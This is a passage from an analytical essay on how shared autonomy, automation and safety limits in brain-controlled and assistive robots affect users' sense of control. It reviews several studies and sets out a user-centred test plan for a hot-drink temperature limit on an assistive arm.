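*Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (2026) describes an experiment with 30 healthy adults in 15 pairs. Each person had a mobile robot in a simulated kitchen, and each pair had ten minutes to bring both people the meal and drink the researchers assigned them.

In the most manual version, participants drove the robot by looking at zones on a screen. They also selected objects by looking at them, then chose an action by imagining a movement, which an EEG cap detected. With shared control, they looked at a destination and the robot drove there by itself. With full automation, they used the EEG cap to choose a meal and a drink, and the robot did everything else.

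Participants could clench their jaw to cancel a choice before the robot acted on it. The robot then carried out the other of the two options, so a user who wanted neither had no way to refuse both.

| | Most manual | Shared control | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that succeeded | 2 of 15 (13.3%) | 12 of 15 (80%) | 10 of 15 (66.7%) |
| Average completion time | 483 seconds | 425 seconds | 151 seconds |
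| Average time spent giving commands | 250 seconds | 143 seconds | 17 seconds |

The difference between 80% and 66.7% is two pairs and wasn't statistically significant. Both versions did significantly better than the most manual one. No pair ran out of time with full automation, so all five failures must have involved a wrong item. Full automation had the lowest workload and the best usability ratings, and participants generally preferred it for routine tasks, though they wanted to be able to intervene.

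The agency scores are less clear than the paper's summary implies. The level of automation had a barely significant overall effect on feelings of being in control (p = 0.046), but no two versions differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. The difference closest to significance was the higher score for shared control than for full automation (p = 0.065). Feelings of helplessness didn't differ significantly. The paper's introduction states that people rated the most manual version significantly worse for sense of agency, but its results don't support this. The study used Tapal and colleagues' scale, which measures general beliefs, so a real difference between the versions might not have appeared in the scores.

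The comparison is also confounded because people selected objects with an eye tracker under shared control but with the EEG cap under full automation. In tests on recorded data, the EEG decoder chose correctly between two options 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A pair needed four correct choices, two for each person. If the decoder was no better during the task, it would get all four right about 12% of the time (0.59⁴).

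The jaw clench probably accounted for the difference. The clench detector was right 96% of the time, so if users noticed every mistake and a clench switched to the other item, they would get all four choices right about 85% of the time (0.96⁴). They could have chosen their meals by jaw clench alone, without the EEG cap. Someone who can't clench their jaw couldn't correct mistakes this way.

The versions also handled failed grasps differently. The fully automated robot kept retrying on its own, the shared-control robot retried once, and the most manual one waited for new commands. The experiment therefore compares three packages of features, and the paper warns against reading the results as a general verdict on automation. A fairer test would use the same input devices and retry rule for every version.

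Even that test couldn't show what paralysed users want. The participants were able-bodied and had no reason to care whether they got the simulated pasta or the soup. The researchers asked them to guess what people with motor disabilities would prefer, but such guesses are poor evidence. Collier and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people with spinal cord injuries used an assistive robot for three weeks. Full automation took significantly less effort, yet they were more satisfied on average when they steered by hand. Other paralysed users might prefer full automation, especially if steering exhausts them.

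### Robots that users program themselves

Control over how a robot moves is different from control over the rules it follows. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, surveyed 21 people aged 18 to 34 about four versions of a household robot. The participants watched a video of the robot but didn't use it. They rated how much control they would expect to have, on a scale from 1 to 5, and a statistical model of their answers gave these predictions:

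| | The robot acts by itself | A person steers it |
|---|---|---|
| The user programs or steers it | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| A third party programs or steers it | 1.5 | 1.4 |

The third party was the manufacturer in one case and a remote operator in the other. Involving a third party lowered the ratings much more than letting the robot act by itself did. For a user who fully trusted the remote operator, the predicted rating for that robot rose to 2.6, about the same as for the robot the user had programmed.

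Yang and colleagues conclude that people keep their sense of agency when they program a robot themselves, even though the robot then acts alone. Participants kept only some of that sense, since 2.5 is well above 1.5 but still below the midpoint of the scale. The survey also told them that they could take over the user-programmed robot with a controller if they were dissatisfied, but it didn't mention a controller for the fully automated robot. Their ratings may therefore partly reflect being able to override the robot, not just having programmed it.

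Preferences depended on what could go wrong. People mostly favoured robots that act by themselves for watering plants and fetching the mail, but overwhelmingly wanted to steer the robot when it prepared a snack for a child with allergies. The woman might similarly want her arm to fetch an empty cup automatically but want more direct control when the cup is hot. But people who imagine teaching a robot may overestimate how much control they would have after it learned a lesson incorrectly.

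### Why the results seem to conflict

In some experiments, help makes people feel more in control. Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015), in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, had 17 students steer a dot into a square with two keys. In half the trials, when the dot was already heading roughly toward the square, the computer secretly ignored commands that would have turned it away. It ignored between 31.5% and 50.4% of key presses, depending on how slowly the dot responded. On average, the students rated their control higher with this help than without it, and only one noticed what the computer was doing.

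The improvement appeared when the dot responded after 400 or 700 milliseconds, but not after 100. This suggests that people can compare each command with its result and notice mismatches when a device responds promptly, but rely more on whether they are reaching their goal when the response is slow or noisy. Collier and colleagues' participants had a responsive joystick and could see the arm departing from their commands. *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses* likewise notes that better performance may not strengthen the sense of agency in people who already feel firmly in control.

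BCIs often fall on the other side of this line. When Evans and colleagues altered the path of a brain-controlled cursor, the mismatch generally weakened people's sense of agency, but the change could strengthen it by correcting a poorly controlled movement. In the kitchen experiment, the most manual version was so difficult that users may have felt little control for automation to take away. Yang and colleagues' participants had no movements to compare with their commands, so they probably judged who was in charge.

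This explanation doesn't account for the racing simulator result, where arrows revealed each correction, yet drivers felt more in control with frequent small corrections than with rarer, larger ones. Visible help may be acceptable when it does what the person was already trying to do. Wen, Yun and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Deceleration Assistance Mitigated the Trade-off Between Sense of Agency and Driving Performance*, using a driving simulator in which the car began to brake 100 milliseconds after another vehicle cut in. The drivers had instructions to slow down too, and the automatic braking reduced the usual loss of agency.

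If this account is right, the same copilot could make someone with a weak decoder feel more in control and someone with a good decoder feel less in control. A user might therefore welcome a limit at first but find it annoying after her decoder improves.

### Feeling in control while being steered

*Control Without Control* (Gupta, Puthuveetil et al., 2026) analysed feedback on two feeding robots that respond to people's natural behaviour. One uses sensors in a pair of glasses to detect when the person is chewing or talking, and waits until they finish. The other adjusts its speed and distance in response to facial expressions and head movements. Many participants felt in control without giving any commands, although some preferred to open their mouths as a deliberate signal. One user of the second robot said, "I really felt I could stop it with my reactions." Whether the person can actually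 stop the robot has to be tested separately. Only two of the 43 participants across both studies had motor impairments.

A device can also steer what a person chooses. Suppose the woman's care home wants her to drink more juice, so it sets the arm's menu to offer juice first. Selecting coffee takes three more mental commands, which tire her. She picks juice most mornings, and the arm brings it as she asked.

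In another month, the menu is neutral, but the arm slows down whenever a hot cup comes near her face. She finds this irritating every time. She still gets coffee whenever she wants it, as hot as she likes, and she can switch the slowing off. With invented figures for 20 mornings, the two months might look like this:

| Measure | Juice first on the menu | Arm slows near her face |
|---|---|---|
| Share of movement time with changed commands | 0% | 30% |
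| Drinks delivered as requested | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Her rating of control, from 1 to 5 | 4.6 | 2.4 |
| Mornings with the drink she would pick from a neutral menu | 9 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The juice menu does as well as the slowing or better on the first three measures, but it has changed what she drinks without her agreement. The slowing makes her feel restricted but leaves every important choice with her. Only the last row shows this difference, and the care home can't fill it in unless it tries the menu in a different order or asks her what she wants before she sees it.

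### A test plan for a new limit

Suppose a manufacturer wants to add the 60 °C rule to every arm it sells. The participants should be people who already use the arm, including joystick users, BCI users and people with weak signals. Twelve participants might be realistic. Healthy volunteers can help find faults beforehand, but their ratings shouldn't decide the result. *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity* describes a man with tetraplegia (paralysis of all four limbs) who rated his own sense of agency while using an implanted BCI, so researchers can ask users directly. Carers should report spills and the help they gave, but shouldn't answer for the user.

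Each person would try three versions of the same arm in random order: one with a temperature warning, one with an overridable block and one with an absolute block. The input device, cup and rule for retries should stay the same. In *Blending of brain-machine interface and vision-guided autonomous robotics improves neuroprosthetic arm performance* (2016), Downey, Weiss and colleagues used a similar design with two people who had tetraplegia and brain implants. They randomised the order of trials with and without robotic help and didn't tell participants which was which. Hiding a hard limit would be wrong, because users need to know why the arm has stopped, and they would soon notice the limit anyway.

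Before the test, each participant would list what they want to do with the arm and mark what matters most. Every evening, they would note what they had wanted to do that day, whether they had managed it and whether somebody else had done it for them. The arm would log commands, actual movements, temperatures, blocks and overrides, but no raw brain signals. Participants would rate their control after a few ordinary tasks each week, and an interviewer would ask whether there was anything they had stopped trying to do.

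The test should begin with two weeks on the participants' existing settings, followed by four weeks on each version, for a total of 14 weeks. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) mentions a feeding robot that two people tested at home for five days. Five days is long enough to try the robot at ordinary meals, but probably too short to find out whether someone gradually gives up making coffee. A further interview after six months would help detect such a change.

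Even 14 weeks won't be long enough to show whether the rule prevents burns. Twelve people having three hot drinks a day each would use about 1,000 cups in four weeks. If the arm spilled one cup in 500, there would be about two spills, far too few to compare the versions. Evidence about injuries would have to come from laboratory tests with a dummy and from incident reports across all the manufacturer's customers.

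The manufacturer and a group of users should agree in advance on what would change the limit. For example:

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| The absolute block stops a competent person from doing something they marked as important | Give that person the overridable version, whatever the average result |
| More than a quarter of blocks turn out to be wrong | Correct the sensor or the rule before selling the absolute version |
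| Ratings of control fall by a full point, but people still reach their own goals | Keep the limit and improve how it moves the arm or explains itself |
| Ratings stay high, but people drop goals from their lists | Find out why, and let them try again without the block |
| Someone suffers a serious burn | Pause the test and check which version would have prevented it |

The numbers are judgements about how much loss is acceptable, so users should help set them. A test of a speed cap would need a different first rule, because a driver's wish to go faster doesn't outweigh a pedestrian's safety. But if the cap repeatedly enforced the wrong speed limit or kept people from reaching urgent care, the manufacturer should change it, even if most drivers had stopped noticing it.
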